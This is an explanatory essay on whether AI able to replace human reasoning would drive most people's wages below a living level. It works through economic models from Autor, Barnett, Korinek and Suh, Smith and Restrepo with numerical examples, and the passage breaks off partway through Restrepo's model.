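# Would AI That Can Replace Human Reasoning Make Most People Economically Redundant?

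## What would it mean for most people to be economically redundant?

People are economically redundant when they are able and willing to work but cannot sell their labour for enough to live on. In *Preparing for the (Non-Existent?) Future of Work*, Korinek and Juelfs (2022) consider increasingly intelligent machines that substitute for human labour and drive down wages. They list several concerns about such a world, "culminating in the economic redundancy of labor". Some economists and artificial intelligence (AI) researchers think that machines able to do any reasoning a person can do would make most people redundant in this sense. Others expect people to keep well-paid work because machines will leave some tasks undone, new kinds of work will appear, or customers will want a human being to serve them.

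The definition concerns only labour. A landlord whose work nobody would buy is economically redundant but may still live very comfortably. Whether redundant people are also poor depends on who owns the machines and how governments share out the income.

### Four outcomes that people confuse

People warning about AI and jobs often switch between mass unemployment, falling wages, a falling labour share of income and wages too low to live on, though any of these can happen without the others.

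Mass unemployment means that a great many people want a job at the going rate of pay and cannot find one. It can happen while wages are good. When a steel mill closes, thousands of people in the surrounding town may be out of work even though steelworkers elsewhere earn as much as before. Unemployment can also be very low where pay is terrible, because people with no savings and no benefits take whatever work they can get. If nearly everyone in a rich country had a job at a dollar an hour, the country would have full employment, but at today's prices its population would be economically redundant. Official unemployment figures also leave out people who have stopped looking for work, so they could understate a collapse in the demand for labour.

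When wages fall, an hour of work buys less. A drop from $40 an hour to $30 is a serious loss for a household with a mortgage, but a person who earns $30 an hour is far from redundant.

The labour share is the fraction of national income that goes to workers; the rest goes to the owners of capital, such as machines, buildings and land. When the labour share falls, workers may still earn more in total than before if national income has grown enough.

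A person becomes economically redundant when the best wage they can get is too low to live on. At its strictest, this threshold is the subsistence wage, which is just enough to keep a person alive, but most people in rich countries would set the threshold much higher. It also depends on prices, so it would fall if machines made food and clothing very cheap and rise if rents went up.

### Wages, the labour share and output

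A single piece of arithmetic connects these quantities:

average wage = labour share × output per worker

By definition, pay per worker equals output per worker times the labour share, which is total pay divided by total output. Suppose output is $100 per hour of work, workers receive 60% of it, and a person needs $20 an hour to live.

| | Labour share | Output per hour of work | Average wage |
|---|---|---|---|
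| Starting point | 60% | $100 | $60 |
| Share halves, output triples | 30% | $300 | $90 |
| Share halves, output rises by half | 30% | $150 | $45 |
| Share falls to 5%, output triples | 5% | $300 | $15 |

If the labour share halves, output must double to keep the average wage unchanged. The wage rises by 50% if output triples and falls by 25% if output grows by only 50%. The average worker becomes redundant only in the bottom row, where output would have to reach $400 an hour, four times the starting level, to bring the wage back to $20. Predicting wages from a forecast that the labour share will collapse therefore also requires a forecast of output growth.

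The identity can't show how most people would fare, because it gives only an average wage for those who have work. Ten workers can average $90 an hour when one earns $810 and the other nine earn $10 each. If half the workforce lost their jobs and the other half, with better machines, produced the same total, output per worker would double. The average wage could double too, while half of the former workers earned nothing. Because the identity is bookkeeping, it also doesn't explain why the share or the output would change. That requires an account of how employers decide what to pay.

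### What sets a wage

In a competitive market, the wage settles at the marginal product of labour, the extra output from one more hour of work. Suppose a café with one barista sells 30 coffees an hour. A second barista adds 20 more and a third adds only 10, because the machine is busy and the queue is short. If each coffee brings in $2 after the cost of beans and milk, the three baristas add $60, $40 and $20 an hour. At a going wage of $30, the owner hires two and would lose money on a third.

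Suppose instead that the wage were only $15, and that the town had just enough baristas for two in each café. Every owner would want a third, who would bring in $20 an hour, but could get one only by hiring from a rival. The owners would bid against one another until pay reached about $20, when another barista would add no more than he or she cost. Pay therefore depends on what the last hour of work brings in, not on how much customers value coffee as a whole. Employers often have monopsony power, which lets them pay less than this because their workers cannot easily leave, while minimum wages and unions can raise pay. The competitive wage is still the usual reference point, and both sides of the AI debate mostly argue from it.

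A machine can raise or lower a wage by changing what the last hour of work is worth. To see which will happen, economists break jobs into tasks, units of work that an employer can assign to a person or a machine. A nurse's shift, for example, includes writing notes, working out doses, lifting patients and calming them down, and software may take over the notes but not the lifting.

A machine is a substitute for a worker in a task if the employer can use it in place of the worker, as a dishwasher replaces a person at the sink. Substitutes limit pay. If a kiosk can pour the same coffee for $8 an hour, no café will pay a person much more than that to pour it. A complement makes the worker who uses it more valuable. A delivery van usually needs a driver, and a faster van lets the same driver deliver more parcels. One device can be both. Satellite navigation substitutes for an experienced taxi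 driver's memorised street map and complements a newcomer who can drive but does not know the city.

The elasticity of substitution measures this as the percentage by which employers change the ratio of two inputs when their relative price changes by 1%. If machine time becomes 10% cheaper relative to human time and the elasticity is 2, firms raise their ratio of machine hours to human hours by about 20%. That increase outweighs the lower price, so machines take a larger share of spending and the labour share falls. With an elasticity of 0.5, the ratio rises by only about 5%, which does not make up for the lower price, so the labour share rises. At exactly 1, the two effects cancel. Economists therefore call inputs substitutes when the elasticity is above 1 and complements when it is below 1. The size of the elasticity between AI and human labour is one of the main points in dispute.

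### Would anyone be missed?

In *Some (Labor) Economics of Artificial Intelligence*, a set of lecture slides, the labour economist David Autor (2026) tells his MIT students to imagine that everybody stayed at home today and asks, "Would we be missed?" He then compares two simple economies. A version with a single group of workers is enough to see how they differ.

Before full automation, some tasks still need people. Output is Y = Q^(1−α) × L^α, where Q is compute (the computing capacity available to run AI systems), L is hours of human work, and α is the share of tasks that only people can do. Autor calls these tasks bottlenecks because they limit total output however much compute there is. The marginal product of an hour of work is α × Y / L, so it rises in proportion to output if hours stay the same. If α is one half, 100 hours of work and 100 units of compute produce an output of 100,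 and one more hour adds about 0.5. With a hundred times as much compute, output is 1,000 and one more hour adds about 5. The wage rises tenfold, with no change in people's effort or skills, because human work is scarce relative to compute.

After full automation, machines can do every task, and an hour of human work is worth only the compute it saves. Output becomes Y = A × (Q + κL), where A is a general productivity level, Q is compute, L is hours of human work, and κ is the compute a machine needs to replace one of those hours. If A is 1 and κ is 0.5, then 100 units of compute and 100 hours of work produce 150 units of output, and one more hour adds 0.5. With 10,000 units of compute, output is 10,050 and one more hour still adds 0.5. Labour's share of output has fallen from a third to about half of one per cent, but the wage has stayed the same. Whether the workers are redundant depends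 on whether 0.5 units of output per hour will feed and house a person. If better software let a machine do the same hour's work with a tenth of the compute, κ and the wage would both drop to 0.05.

Autor says the second economy has "plenty of work" and that it does not matter whether humans do it. This answers economists' long-standing objection that fears about machines rest on the lump-of-labour fallacy, the mistaken belief that an economy contains a fixed amount of work, so that every task a machine takes is one fewer for people. Korinek and Juelfs (2023) open *Preparing for the Non-Existent Future of Work*, a later slide presentation of their argument, with this fallacy and the Luddites, and ask how, given this history, one should interpret predictions that labour will become redundant. In Autor's second economy there is no limit to the amount of work, and the problem is the price of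 an hour of work.

Both economies are extreme. In the first, people's tasks are assumed to keep the same share of income forever, and no machine ever learns to do them. In the second, nobody cares whether a person or a machine does the work. Most of the serious disagreement is about where an economy with very capable AI would fall between the two.

### Machines that reason and machines that do everything

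Here, artificial general intelligence (AGI) means AI that can do every task employers pay people to do, including physical tasks done through machines, such as repairing a boiler. The term does not clearly distinguish such AI from AI that can replace only human reasoning. Under the definition used here, a system that could do all desk work and nothing else would not count as AGI.

Even AI that replaces only reasoning breaks with history. Zeytoon-Nejad (2026) observes in *AI and the Economy* that earlier machines mostly replaced physical effort and complemented human thinking, whereas AI increasingly replaces the thinking. *Workers' Incentives and the Optimal Taxation of AI* (2026) models this shift with two groups of workers, one better at cognitive tasks and the other at manual ones. It assumes that AI complements manual labour more than cognitive labour, so office workers' pay advantage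 shrinks as AI spreads.

*Moravec's Paradox and Restrepo's Model* (2025) distinguishes tasks by how much compute it takes to match one unit of human work. Moravec's paradox is the observation that abilities people find easy, such as walking and grasping, are hard for machines, while much that people find difficult is easy for machines. In the model, the amount of compute needed for cognitive tasks settles at a modest level. It is far higher for physical tasks, and infinite for some of them, so only people can ever do those.

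Some invented prices show how this affects pay. Suppose a machine needs 10 units of compute to match an hour of human bookkeeping and 5,000 to match an hour of laundry folding, at ten cents a unit. The machine costs $1 an hour as a bookkeeper and $500 as a folder, so human bookkeepers can charge no more than $1, while a person can still fold laundry for $25. If compute then becomes a hundred times cheaper, the machine folds for $5 an hour, and the person must match that or stop. As long as every task takes a finite amount of compute, falling compute prices lower pay in physical jobs too, only later. Workers have lasting protection only under the strong assumption that some tasks take an infinite amount of compute. The human body folds laundry on roughly a hundred watts, so it is hard to name a physical law that would stop a machine from ever doing it cheaply.

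Many arguments in the debate apply to only one of the two cases. The argument that plumbers and care workers are safe because software has no hands applies only to AI without capable robots. Autor's second economy, in which each worker's wage equals the cost of the compute their work saves, requires machines that can do all tasks, not only reasoning.

By late 2026, reasoning AI was well ahead of robots, and both were improving fast. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimated that in October the company's AI agents, programs that carry out many-step jobs on a computer, finished without human help 46% of the research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. According to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026), the figure for tasks of four to eight hours rose from 13% to 35%, and success ranged from 25% for writing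 the code that runs and serves models to 79% for monitoring training runs. OpenAI cautioned that its researchers may have changed which tasks they hand over. For physical work, Artificial Analysis' *Can language models drive a humanoid robot?* (2026) tested language models controlling a simulated humanoid in ten household and light industrial tasks. The best model, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, succeeded in 61 of 100 attempts. It succeeded every time with a toy piano, an abacus and a conveyor belt, but all the models together got only five dishes into a dishwasher rack in 90 attempts, and none got any laundry into the washing machine. 量子位's *GPT-6.2 Astra再次暴击具身模型* (2026) reports that the same model averaged 41.2% over 16 tasks on real two-armed robots, up from 19.6% for its predecessor two months earlier. Playground's *The Robot Frontier Is Accelerating* (2026), which tracks five robot benchmarks,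 found that the best system could do 43% of the tasks reliably, meaning in at least four attempts out of five, compared with 25% three months earlier, though robots were still slow.

OpenAI's research staff already work beside machines that do much of their reasoning, and the evidence from them is mixed. In a September report, OpenAI wrote that people still set its research priorities and judge which results to pursue, and that over half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks had needed at least one human intervention. It expected the least automatable tasks to take up more of researchers' effort and become the bottlenecks, as in Autor's first economy but on a small scale. But *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (The Rundown AI, 2026) reports that when the company asked its researchers what they would give up for their agents, the median answer in a survey of 101 people was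 40% of their team's headcount for three months of access. The choice was hypothetical, and research at an AI company is very different from most jobs. Still, the answer suggests that these researchers already regard many colleagues as replaceable at the margin, which is where wages are set. One of them had "no confidence" that the human edge in ideas would last.

If people lose that edge, they will need something else to sell. It must be scarce, meaning that machines cannot cheaply produce more of it, and valuable enough for others to pay a living wage for it. Manual skill is one candidate, as long as robots cannot do everyday tasks such as loading a dishwasher. Others are the authority to make decisions and answer for them, and being human, where customers care about that. The two sides disagree about whether most people could still supply anything scarce and valuable once machines can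 reason as well as people.

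## How could a reasoning AI drive most people's wages down?

The American mathematician Norbert Wiener made an early version of the argument in *Cybernetics* (1948). He wrote that machines had devalued the human arm in the first industrial revolution by competing with it. No American labourer with a pick and shovel, he wrote, could live on a wage low enough to compete with a steam shovel. He thought the new computing machines were bound to devalue the brain too, "at least in its simpler and more routine decisions". Skilled scientists and administrators might survive, as some skilled carpenters and dressmakers had survived the first revolution. People of average ability or below would have "nothing to sell that it is worth anyone's money to buy".

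Norbert Wiener likened automatic machinery to slave labour, and argued that anyone who competes with slaves has to accept the conditions of slaves. His remedy was a society based on values other than buying and selling. He took the warning to American trade union officials, who listened sympathetically, but he judged the unions unprepared for questions so far from shop-floor disputes.

After the steam shovel, nobody could make a living digging by hand, but most former diggers eventually earned a living at something else. An argument that wages would fall everywhere has to show that machines could also do whatever work people moved into, and that the extra machine work would lower pay as well as raise output. Hanson's *Economic Growth Given Machine Intelligence* (2001) was an early formal attempt. In its model, computers at first do only the few jobs they are best at, and human wages rise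 as computers improve. Later, computers do most jobs, and wages can fall as fast as the price of computers.

### AI as a flood of new workers

Matthew Barnett gives the simplest modern version of this argument in *AGI could drive wages below subsistence level* (Epoch AI, 2025). He assumes that AGI could also take on any new tasks that appear. Deploying it widely would then have the same effect on the labour market as a huge increase in the number of workers. The increase could be quick, because AI workers are software and can be copied as fast as firms can make the hardware to run them. The world's computing capacity doubles every few years, and is much easier to expand than infrastructure such as the American railway network.

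Barnett works with a standard formula for national output, to which one can give illustrative numbers:

Y = A × L^0.6 × K^0.3 × W^0.1

Here L is labour, both human and artificial, K is capital such as buildings and vehicles, W is land, and A is the level of technology. Each exponent is the share of income that goes to that input. The competitive wage is the marginal product of labour, 0.6 × A × K^0.3 × W^0.1 ÷ L^0.4. More capital or better technology raises the wage, and more labour lowers it. Suppose the wage starts at $30 an hour and the amount of land is fixed.

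| Labour | Capital | Technology | Output | Wage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ×1 | ×1 | ×1 | ×1 | $30 |
| ×10 | ×1 | ×1 | ×4 | $12 |
| ×10 | ×10 | ×1 | ×8 | $24 |
| ×1,000 | ×1,000 | ×1 | ×500 | $15 |
| ×1,000 | ×1,000 | ×2 | ×1,000 | $30 |

If the number of workers grows tenfold and the amount of equipment stays the same, the wage falls by 60%. If capital also grows tenfold, the wage falls by only 21%, entirely because land is fixed. Barnett explains this by imagining an exact copy of the Earth, with every worker, tool and field duplicated. Two Earths would produce twice as much as one, and wages would not change. But investment can duplicate workers and tools, not land, so each worker ends up with less of it. A thousandfold rise in labour and capital halves the wage, and technology would have to double to offset that.

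The economy in the fourth row is 500 times richer than at the start. Labour as a whole still earns 60% of income, but people are now a thousandth of the workforce and receive only 0.06% of income. The owners of the AI receive the rest of labour's share.

### Would land and energy run short?

With these numbers, land scarcity alone would push the wage from $30 down to $1 only if labour and capital both grew about 600 trillion-fold while technology stayed the same. If capital stayed fixed, a 5,000-fold increase in labour would be enough. A wage crash within a few decades would therefore require a shortage of equipment, and land would play little part.

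Giving land a tenth of income is also generous. In *Economic Growth under Transformative AI* (2023, revised 2025), a review of growth models, Trammell and Korinek put the income share of natural resources below 5% and found that it was not rising appreciably. They add that humanity uses energy at less than one five-thousandth of the rate at which sunlight reaches the Earth's surface. If land's exponent is 0.05 and capital's is 0.35, a thousandfold expansion lowers the wage by 29%, and a much smaller improvement in technology would make up the loss.

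Land could still matter more than this. The formula holds land's share of income constant, which amounts to assuming that firms can replace land with machines fairly easily. If they can't, land's share climbs towards 100% as machines multiply, and growth stalls.

People also need food, and most food takes land to grow. In the thousandfold example, the rent on an acre rises 500 times while the wage halves, so an hour's pay rents a thousandth as much land as before. Doubling A doesn't change this, since it doubles both the wage and the rent. Barnett imagines AI operators bidding up the price of land until a person's wages no longer buy enough food. Whether that would happen depends partly on how much food people could learn to grow on an acre.

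In an economy with only human workers, wages can't stay below subsistence for long, because the population would shrink and the scarcity of workers would push wages back up. With AI, wages can fall to the cost of running a machine that does the same work, even if that is below subsistence. A machine that matched a person while using 100 watts, about as much power as the human body, would use about one cent of electricity an hour at ten cents a kilowatt-hour.

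Barnett estimates a roughly 1 in 3 chance that wages crash below subsistence within 20 years, and a 2 in 3 chance within 100 years. These are personal guesses. He doesn't derive them from the formula, which contains no dates.

Barnett is fairly optimistic about the first years after AGI, because AI would also speed up construction and invention, so capital (K) and technology (A) would grow along with labour (L). In the example, the wage holds steady if technology grows about a tenth as fast as labour and capital. Trammell and Korinek estimate that technology that makes labour more productive has grown about 2% a year since the Industrial Revolution. That is equivalent to A growing about 1.2% a year, which would offset labour and capital growing 13% a year. If labour and capital doubled every year, A would have to grow about 7% a year. Barnett also expects protective laws, customers who prefer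 people, and distrust of AI managers to support some wages for a while.

Barnett's long-run pessimism comes from the limits of invention. Productivity growth of just 1% a year for 30,000 years would multiply productivity by about 10^129, far more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. Once invention slows, he expects a growing population of AIs to strain the limited supply of land, as growing human populations did before the Industrial Revolution. That seems right for the very distant future, but it is almost no help in predicting wages in 2045. The 1-in-3 estimate depends much more on whether equipment and technology keep up in the meantime. It also covers only wages, and Barnett expects that people could live comfortably on investments, state benefits or charity.

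### The race between automation and investment

Barnett's AI can do every task from the start, whereas in Korinek and Suh's *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI* (2024), machines take over tasks one after another. Korinek and Suh divide work into very small tasks, such as recalling a theory or reading the expression on a student's face, and rank them by complexity, ideally measured by the compute a machine needs to do them. As computing power grows, the frontier of automation moves up the ranking. Firms can use either a machine or a person for tasks below the frontier, but need a person for tasks above it. The tasks are complements, so a firm can't easily make up for too little of one by doing more of another.

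Automating more tasks has two opposite effects on pay. Plentiful machines do more of the work, which raises output and makes the remaining human tasks more valuable. But people crowd into fewer tasks, which lowers the value of each extra hour of work. To see how the balance shifts, suppose the model has ten units of capital for each worker and an elasticity of substitution between tasks of 0.5. If Φ is the share of tasks that machines can do, output per worker is 1 ÷ [Φ²/10 + (1−Φ)²], and the wage is [(1−Φ) × output per worker]².

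| Share of tasks machines can do | Output per worker | Wage |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| 50% | 3.6 | 3.3 |
| 70% | 7.2 | 4.7 |
| 80% | 9.6 | 3.7 |
| 90% | 11.0 | 1.2 |
| 91% or more | 11.0 | 1.0 |

When 70% of tasks are automated, each automated task has about 14 units of capital and each human task has only 3.3 units of labour, so workers are scarce and well paid. At 90%, the figures are 11 and 10, and that scarcity has almost disappeared. Past 91%, some people have to take tasks that machines also do, and a worker earns only what a unit of capital earns, much as in Autor's fully automated economy.

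The wage therefore loses three-quarters of its value as the share of tasks machines can do rises from 70% to 90%, even though only people can do the remaining tenth. In an example from Korinek and Suh, where tasks are even harder to substitute for one another, wages rise steeply until machines can do about 80% of tasks and then drop by about 85%. The point at which labour stops being scarce depends only on capital per worker, not on how easily tasks substitute for one another. So a bottleneck task pays well only while few people are available to do it compared with the machines doing everything else.

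Rich economies may still be on the rising side of this hump. *Resolving the automation paradox* (2026) derives the labour share that would maximise wages in a competitive economy. The actual share was above that level in all twelve countries studied, including the United States, which implies that further automation should raise wages. This result fits the top half of the table but gives no reassurance about the bottom half.

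More capital can postpone the fall. When machines can do 90% of tasks, the wage is 30.5 with 100 units of capital per worker, compared with 1.2 with ten units. Korinek and Suh therefore describe wages as the outcome of a race between automation and capital accumulation.

How the race ends depends partly on how complex human work can get. If there is no limit, machines can never do every task, and wages can rise forever if enough difficult tasks remain. But if machines take over those tasks too quickly, wages eventually collapse even without full automation. If there is a limit, perhaps because a human brain has finite computing capacity, machines reach it in finite time and wages collapse however much people save.

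Korinek and Suh simulate four cases, starting from an economy in which workers receive about two-thirds of income:

- In the business-as-usual case, machines take over 1% of the remaining human tasks each year. Output grows by about 2% a year, and wages rise nearly as fast.
- When machines can do everything after 20 years, wages grow slightly and then collapse before full automation.
- When full automation takes five years, the collapse comes after about three.
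- In the fourth case, a burst of automation is followed by slow progress on a long tail of hard tasks. Wages collapse, then start to recover around the ninth year, once investors have built enough capital to make people scarce again.

Collapse here means that the wage falls to the return on a unit of capital. In the two cases that reach full automation, it stays there. With the simulations' parameters, that level is about 64% below the starting wage. Philip Trammell (2025), in *The ambiguous effect of full automation on wages*, objects that this level has no particular justification, because another equally reasonable way of modeling machines as they become perfect substitutes for labor gives an arbitrarily different answer. The simulations are good evidence that rapid automation can stop wages from rising along with output, but they can't show whether the remaining wage would be enough to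 live on.

### The speed that is best for wages

When complexity has no upper limit, Korinek and Suh can work out how the pace of automation affects wages in the long run. Their parameters imply the following:

| Share of remaining human tasks taken over each year | Long-run wage growth |
|---|---|
| 1% | 2% a year |
| 5% | 10% a year |
| 9% | 18% a year |
| 14% | 8% a year |
| Above 18% | None, after a collapse |

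In this model, wages grow fastest at a pace of 9%. Below that pace, capital is plentiful and workers would gain if machines took on more tasks. Above it, automation uses up human tasks faster than investors can build the machines that would make the remaining tasks valuable. These numbers are far too high to be a forecast. Growth of 18% a year in the model requires the economy to invest 56% of its output, while the United States invests about a fifth. With less investment, wage growth would peak at a much lower pace, and the danger to wages would begin sooner.

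They also consider a government that slows automation to maximise wage growth in the 20-year case. It lets automation run at its natural pace until year 14 and then holds it back, so wages keep growing instead of collapsing. The lost output is small at first, but eventually the economy gives up almost everything it could have produced. Holding back automation permanently would therefore be a far more expensive way to support workers than letting output grow and sharing it.

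In versions of the model where workers differ in the most complex task they can do, everyone below the automation frontier earns only the return on capital, and those above it share the gains. If skill has no upper limit but few people have much of it, a shrinking elite earns ever more while the proportion of people on the low wage approaches 100%. The average wage could therefore rise while most people's wages fell, which is close to Wiener's picture of the skilled scientist and the average worker. The workers who had invested most in their skills lose the most when the frontier passes them.

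Automating research helps wages because faster invention makes every input more productive and can restart wage growth after a collapse. A resource in fixed supply hurts wages by making each additional machine less productive, so investors eventually stop adding more. In Korinek and Suh's model, when such a resource receives 10% of income and technology stays constant, wages peak after about ten years and labour stops being scarce after 25, even with an endless supply of human tasks. They consider both forces plausible but leave a model combining them to future work.

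### How close a substitute must AI be?

The models above treat AI as a perfect substitute for people in any task it can do. An AI that is good at a job but still benefits from working alongside people would be an imperfect substitute. *Automation and Aging in General Equilibrium* (Yango, 2026) models firms that combine physical capital with a mix of labour and AI. In this model, more AI raises the wage if the elasticity of substitution between labour and AI is below 1/α, where α is physical capital's share of income, and lowers it if the elasticity is above 1/α. With α at 0.33, the threshold is about 3.03.

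The threshold comes from two opposing effects of adding AI. Each person has more AI to work with, which makes an hour of human work more valuable unless the two are perfect substitutes. But more workers, human and artificial, also have to share the same buildings and equipment. This crowding is stronger when α is larger, because output then depends more on buildings and equipment.

Suppose an economy starts with equal amounts of labour and AI, and AI then grows tenfold while physical capital stays the same. In Yango's formula, the wage rises by 28% at an elasticity of 2, stays the same at 3.03, falls by 19% at 5, and falls by 43% if AI is a perfect substitute. At elasticities between 1 and about 3, workers receive a smaller share of output but higher pay.

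Yango considers an elasticity above the threshold implausible and uses 2 as the baseline. Direct estimates for AI are scarce, so the supporting estimates, which range from about 0.4 to 1.3, measure how easily capital in general has replaced labour. Most of that capital needed a person to operate it. An AI that could do a whole job by itself would be a much closer substitute for a worker than a lathe or a spreadsheet, and AGI is by definition close to a perfect substitute. So the threshold is a helpful guide to current AI, but past estimates can't rule out an elasticity above it for a more capable system.

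### Does equipment keep pace?

The threshold assumes that physical capital stays fixed, but a tenfold rise in AI would give investors good reason to build more. One objection to Barnett is that AI is itself a kind of capital, and more capital has always raised wages. This objection has a sound basis, since Trammell and Korinek show that adding capital never reduces the marginal product of labour if capital is all of one kind and there is no shortage of land. They compare humanoid robots to immigrants with the same mix of skills as the existing population. Wages return to their original level once investors have built enough equipment for the newcomers.

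Trammell makes a similar argument that, contrary to a common intuition, a person's wage need not fall just because a robot could do the same work for a kilowatt-hour of electricity. If electricity can do that much, it becomes very valuable, and the owners of power plants can charge a lot for it. Wages would fall if the world were becoming crowded and each additional worker had fewer natural resources to use. Barnett's long-run argument depends on this condition.

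But firms can choose to build robots instead of equipment for people, so cheap robots can lower wages even without a shortage of land. The following example uses invented prices in one of Trammell and Korinek's models. Suppose each worker has $100,000 of equipment and earns $30 an hour, capital's share of income is one-third, and a robot can do everything a worker can. Firms start to build robots when the price of a robot falls below $200,000. After that, they maximize profit by giving each worker, human or robot, equipment worth half the price of a robot.

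| Price of a robot | Equipment per worker | Wage |
|---|---|---|
| $200,000 | $100,000 | $30 |
| $20,000 | $10,000 | $14 |
| $2,000 | $1,000 | $6.50 |
| $200 | $100 | $3 |

When robots are very cheap, it is more profitable to add another robot than to give existing workers better tools. The wage drops by a bit more than half each time the price of robots falls tenfold. A person who needed $20 an hour to live would be economically redundant once robots cost less than about $59,000. Better technology in the rest of the economy would push wages up, so wages fall only if the cost-effectiveness of robots grows more than three times as fast as general productivity. For example, if general productivity grew by 1% a year, wages would stay flat if robots became 3% more cost-effective each year. Given how fast the cost of computing has fallen, it is easy to imagine robots improving faster than that.

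*Robot Arithmetic* (Caselli and Manning, 2019) makes the strongest published case for optimism about wages and capital. It shows that, under plausible assumptions, new technology is unlikely to lower every worker's wage, and that it raises the average wage if investment goods, such as machines, become cheaper relative to consumer goods, as the data suggest they have. This result fits best in an economy where extra saving eventually brings the return on capital back to normal. In the robot example, the return more than quadruples each time the price of robots falls tenfold, and it stays high because building another robot is always profitable. The optimistic result therefore applies better to machines that do part of the work than to machines that can do all of it.

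Even if wages eventually recover, the recovery may take a long time. In *Should We Fear the Robot Revolution?*, an International Monetary Fund working paper, Berg, Buffie and Zanna (2018) treat robots as distinct from traditional capital and assume that only capital owners and skilled workers save. In their main case, real wages fall at first and eventually rise, but the recovery "can easily take generations", so a worker who is 40 when the fall begins might never see it.

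In these models, firms can sell their output even if nobody earns enough from work to buy it, contrary to another common objection. The owners of capital buy it, and much of it consists of new machines. An economy that invests 56% of what it produces depends much less on ordinary shoppers than today's economies do. Such an economy is arithmetically possible, though governments might well refuse to accept it.

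Equipment is an even tighter limit for an AI that can reason but has no capable robots. In *(Artificial) Intelligence saturation and the future of work*, Kording and Marinescu (2025) stress that AI grows at the speed of computing, while physical capital and labour do not. Marinescu warns in a Business Insider article, *The AI pay boost could peak sooner than you think, professor says*, that wage growth may slow once AI has automated about a third of cognitive tasks.

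Office workers who lost their jobs would then look for physical work, which depends on cranes, vans and workshops that can't be copied as software can. Suppose 60 of every 100 workers are in offices and all of them move, so two and a half times as many people share the same equipment. If pay responds to the number of workers as in the first formula above, it falls by about 31% for both newcomers and existing workers. Cheap reasoning would have to make physical work about 44% more valuable to cancel the loss.

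## Does comparative advantage guarantee people well-paid work?

A person who is worse than a machine at every kind of work can still gain by trading with it. Each side gains by specialising in its comparative advantage, the work for which it gives up less other output than the other side would. The economist David Ricardo explained this in 1817 using trade between countries. Economists who doubt that AI will make people redundant often rely on the principle.

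Suppose a machine can bake 100 loaves or sew 50 shirts in an hour, while Maria can bake 4 loaves or sew 1 shirt. Each shirt takes machine time that could have produced 2 loaves, whereas Maria gives up 4 loaves to sew one. She therefore has a comparative advantage in baking, even though the machine bakes 25 times as fast. If she trades with the machine's owner at 3 loaves a shirt, she can bake for an hour, buy a shirt and have a loaf left over. The owner gets 3 loaves for a shirt made in the time the machine needs to bake 2.

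Both sides gain at any price between 2 and 4 loaves a shirt, so Maria's hour might buy anywhere from one shirt to nearly two. The price depends on how many machines there are. If there are more than enough to sew every shirt people want, their owners will use some of them to bake, and competition will bring the price down to 2 loaves a shirt. That is the best price for Maria, but her hourly wage then equals the price of 2.4 minutes of machine time, because a machine can bake her 4 loaves in that time.

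If machines then become twice as fast at baking but no faster at sewing, a shirt costs 4 loaves, and an hour of Maria's baking buys one shirt instead of two, no more than she could have sewn herself in that hour. Comparative advantage guarantees only that trade won't leave her worse off than working alone, provided she still has an oven, flour and cloth, so an hour's work may not buy enough to live on.

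### The opportunity cost of compute

Noah Smith, an economics blogger, applied the principle to AI in *Plentiful, high-paying jobs in the age of AI* (2024). He accepts that AI may one day do every task better than people, but argues that most people could still have well-paid jobs, many of them much like those of 2024. He borrows a textbook example of a venture capitalist who types faster than anyone he could hire. The venture capitalist still employs a secretary because there is only one of him, and an hour spent typing would take an hour away from making deals.

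Compute is the scarce resource for AI. In Smith's example, a gigaflop of compute can provide a medical appointment worth $1,000, while a human doctor's appointment is worth $200. The same gigaflop could do $2,000 worth of electrical engineering, so using it for the appointment would give up $1,000. It therefore makes sense for the human doctor to see the patient, even though the AI is five times better at it.

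The example explains why the doctor has work, but the doctor's pay depends on the price of compute. Suppose five human appointments are as good as one AI appointment, so that a doctor's hour saves a fifth of a gigaflop. At $2,000 a gigaflop, replacing that hour with AI costs $400, and nobody would pay that for work worth $200. If the best remaining engineering projects bring in only $500 a gigaflop, replacing the hour costs $100, and the doctor can't charge more than that. At $50 a gigaflop, the limit is $10, even though the doctor still has a comparative advantage in medicine.

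Smith replies to people who expect compute to become very cheap that a richer society will want more AI, so the opportunity cost of AI will keep rising "without limit". But the relevant opportunity cost is the value of one more unit of compute, which can stay flat or fall even as the total value of all compute rises greatly. Similarly, one more bucket of water is worth little to a city with plenty of water, even though the city could not survive without any.

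Smith's argument has conditions that readers often missed, and in 2026 he reposted the essay with a preface explaining that he had called good jobs possible, not certain. In his argument, people keep well-paid work if something limits the amount of AI without also limiting people. Compute is such a limit, but energy and land are not, because people need them too. Horses kept their comparative advantage in pulling things after motor vehicles arrived, but the land and human labour used to keep them became more valuable in other uses. Smith therefore favours some limit on the energy and land that data centres can use. He also thinks this limit may be unnecessary, because making chips is expensive for reasons besides energy. By a rule of thumb called Rock's Law, the cost of a chip factory doubles every four years.

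### Restrepo's model of an economy with AGI

Pascual Restrepo, a Yale economist who sits on the Economic Advisory Council of the AI company Anthropic, worked out where the value of compute would settle. In *We Won't be Missed* (2025), the economy needs many kinds of work, and either people or compute can do each kind:

work done = hours of human work + (compute used ÷ α)

Here α is the number of units of compute needed to replicate one hour of human work, and it varies by type of work. Output depends on all types of work together, with constant returns to scale, so doubling every input doubles output. Markets are competitive, so pay equals marginal product.

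Restrepo also assumes that AGI exists, meaning that α eventually becomes finite for every kind of work, and that compute keeps growing without limit. AGI need not be used for everything, since some tasks may take more compute than they are worth. For physical work, Restrepo counts the energy that machines use as part of compute. He assigns a very high α to work that seems to need a human touch, such as therapy, arguing that enough compute would make up for the missing human. He asks whether anyone would keep a sick child from a superhuman medical team because it lacked "the human touch".

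Restrepo then divides work into two types. Bottleneck work is essential to growth, meaning that output can't keep growing unless people or machines do ever more of this work, or its price rises without limit. His examples include producing food and energy, logistics, science and national security. People also value supplementary work, but the economy can grow without more of it. This type includes the arts, hospitality, design, customer support and the work of judges. He suspects that academic economics is supplementary too.

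His main result is that compute ends up doing every kind of bottleneck work, sometimes alongside people. This seems to contradict Ricardo, whose theory suggests that people would specialise in some kinds. An invented economy with two kinds of bottleneck work, research and repairs, shows why they might not. Output in dollars is 40 × √(research × repairs), and people supply 100 hours. Replicating an hour of research takes 1 unit of compute, and replicating an hour of repairs takes 5.

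| Units of compute | Output | Value of one more unit of compute | Hourly wage | Labour share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | $2,000 | $20 | $20 | 100% |
| 100 | $4,000 | $20 | $20 | 50% |
| 200 | $5,657 | $14.14 | $28.28 | 50% |
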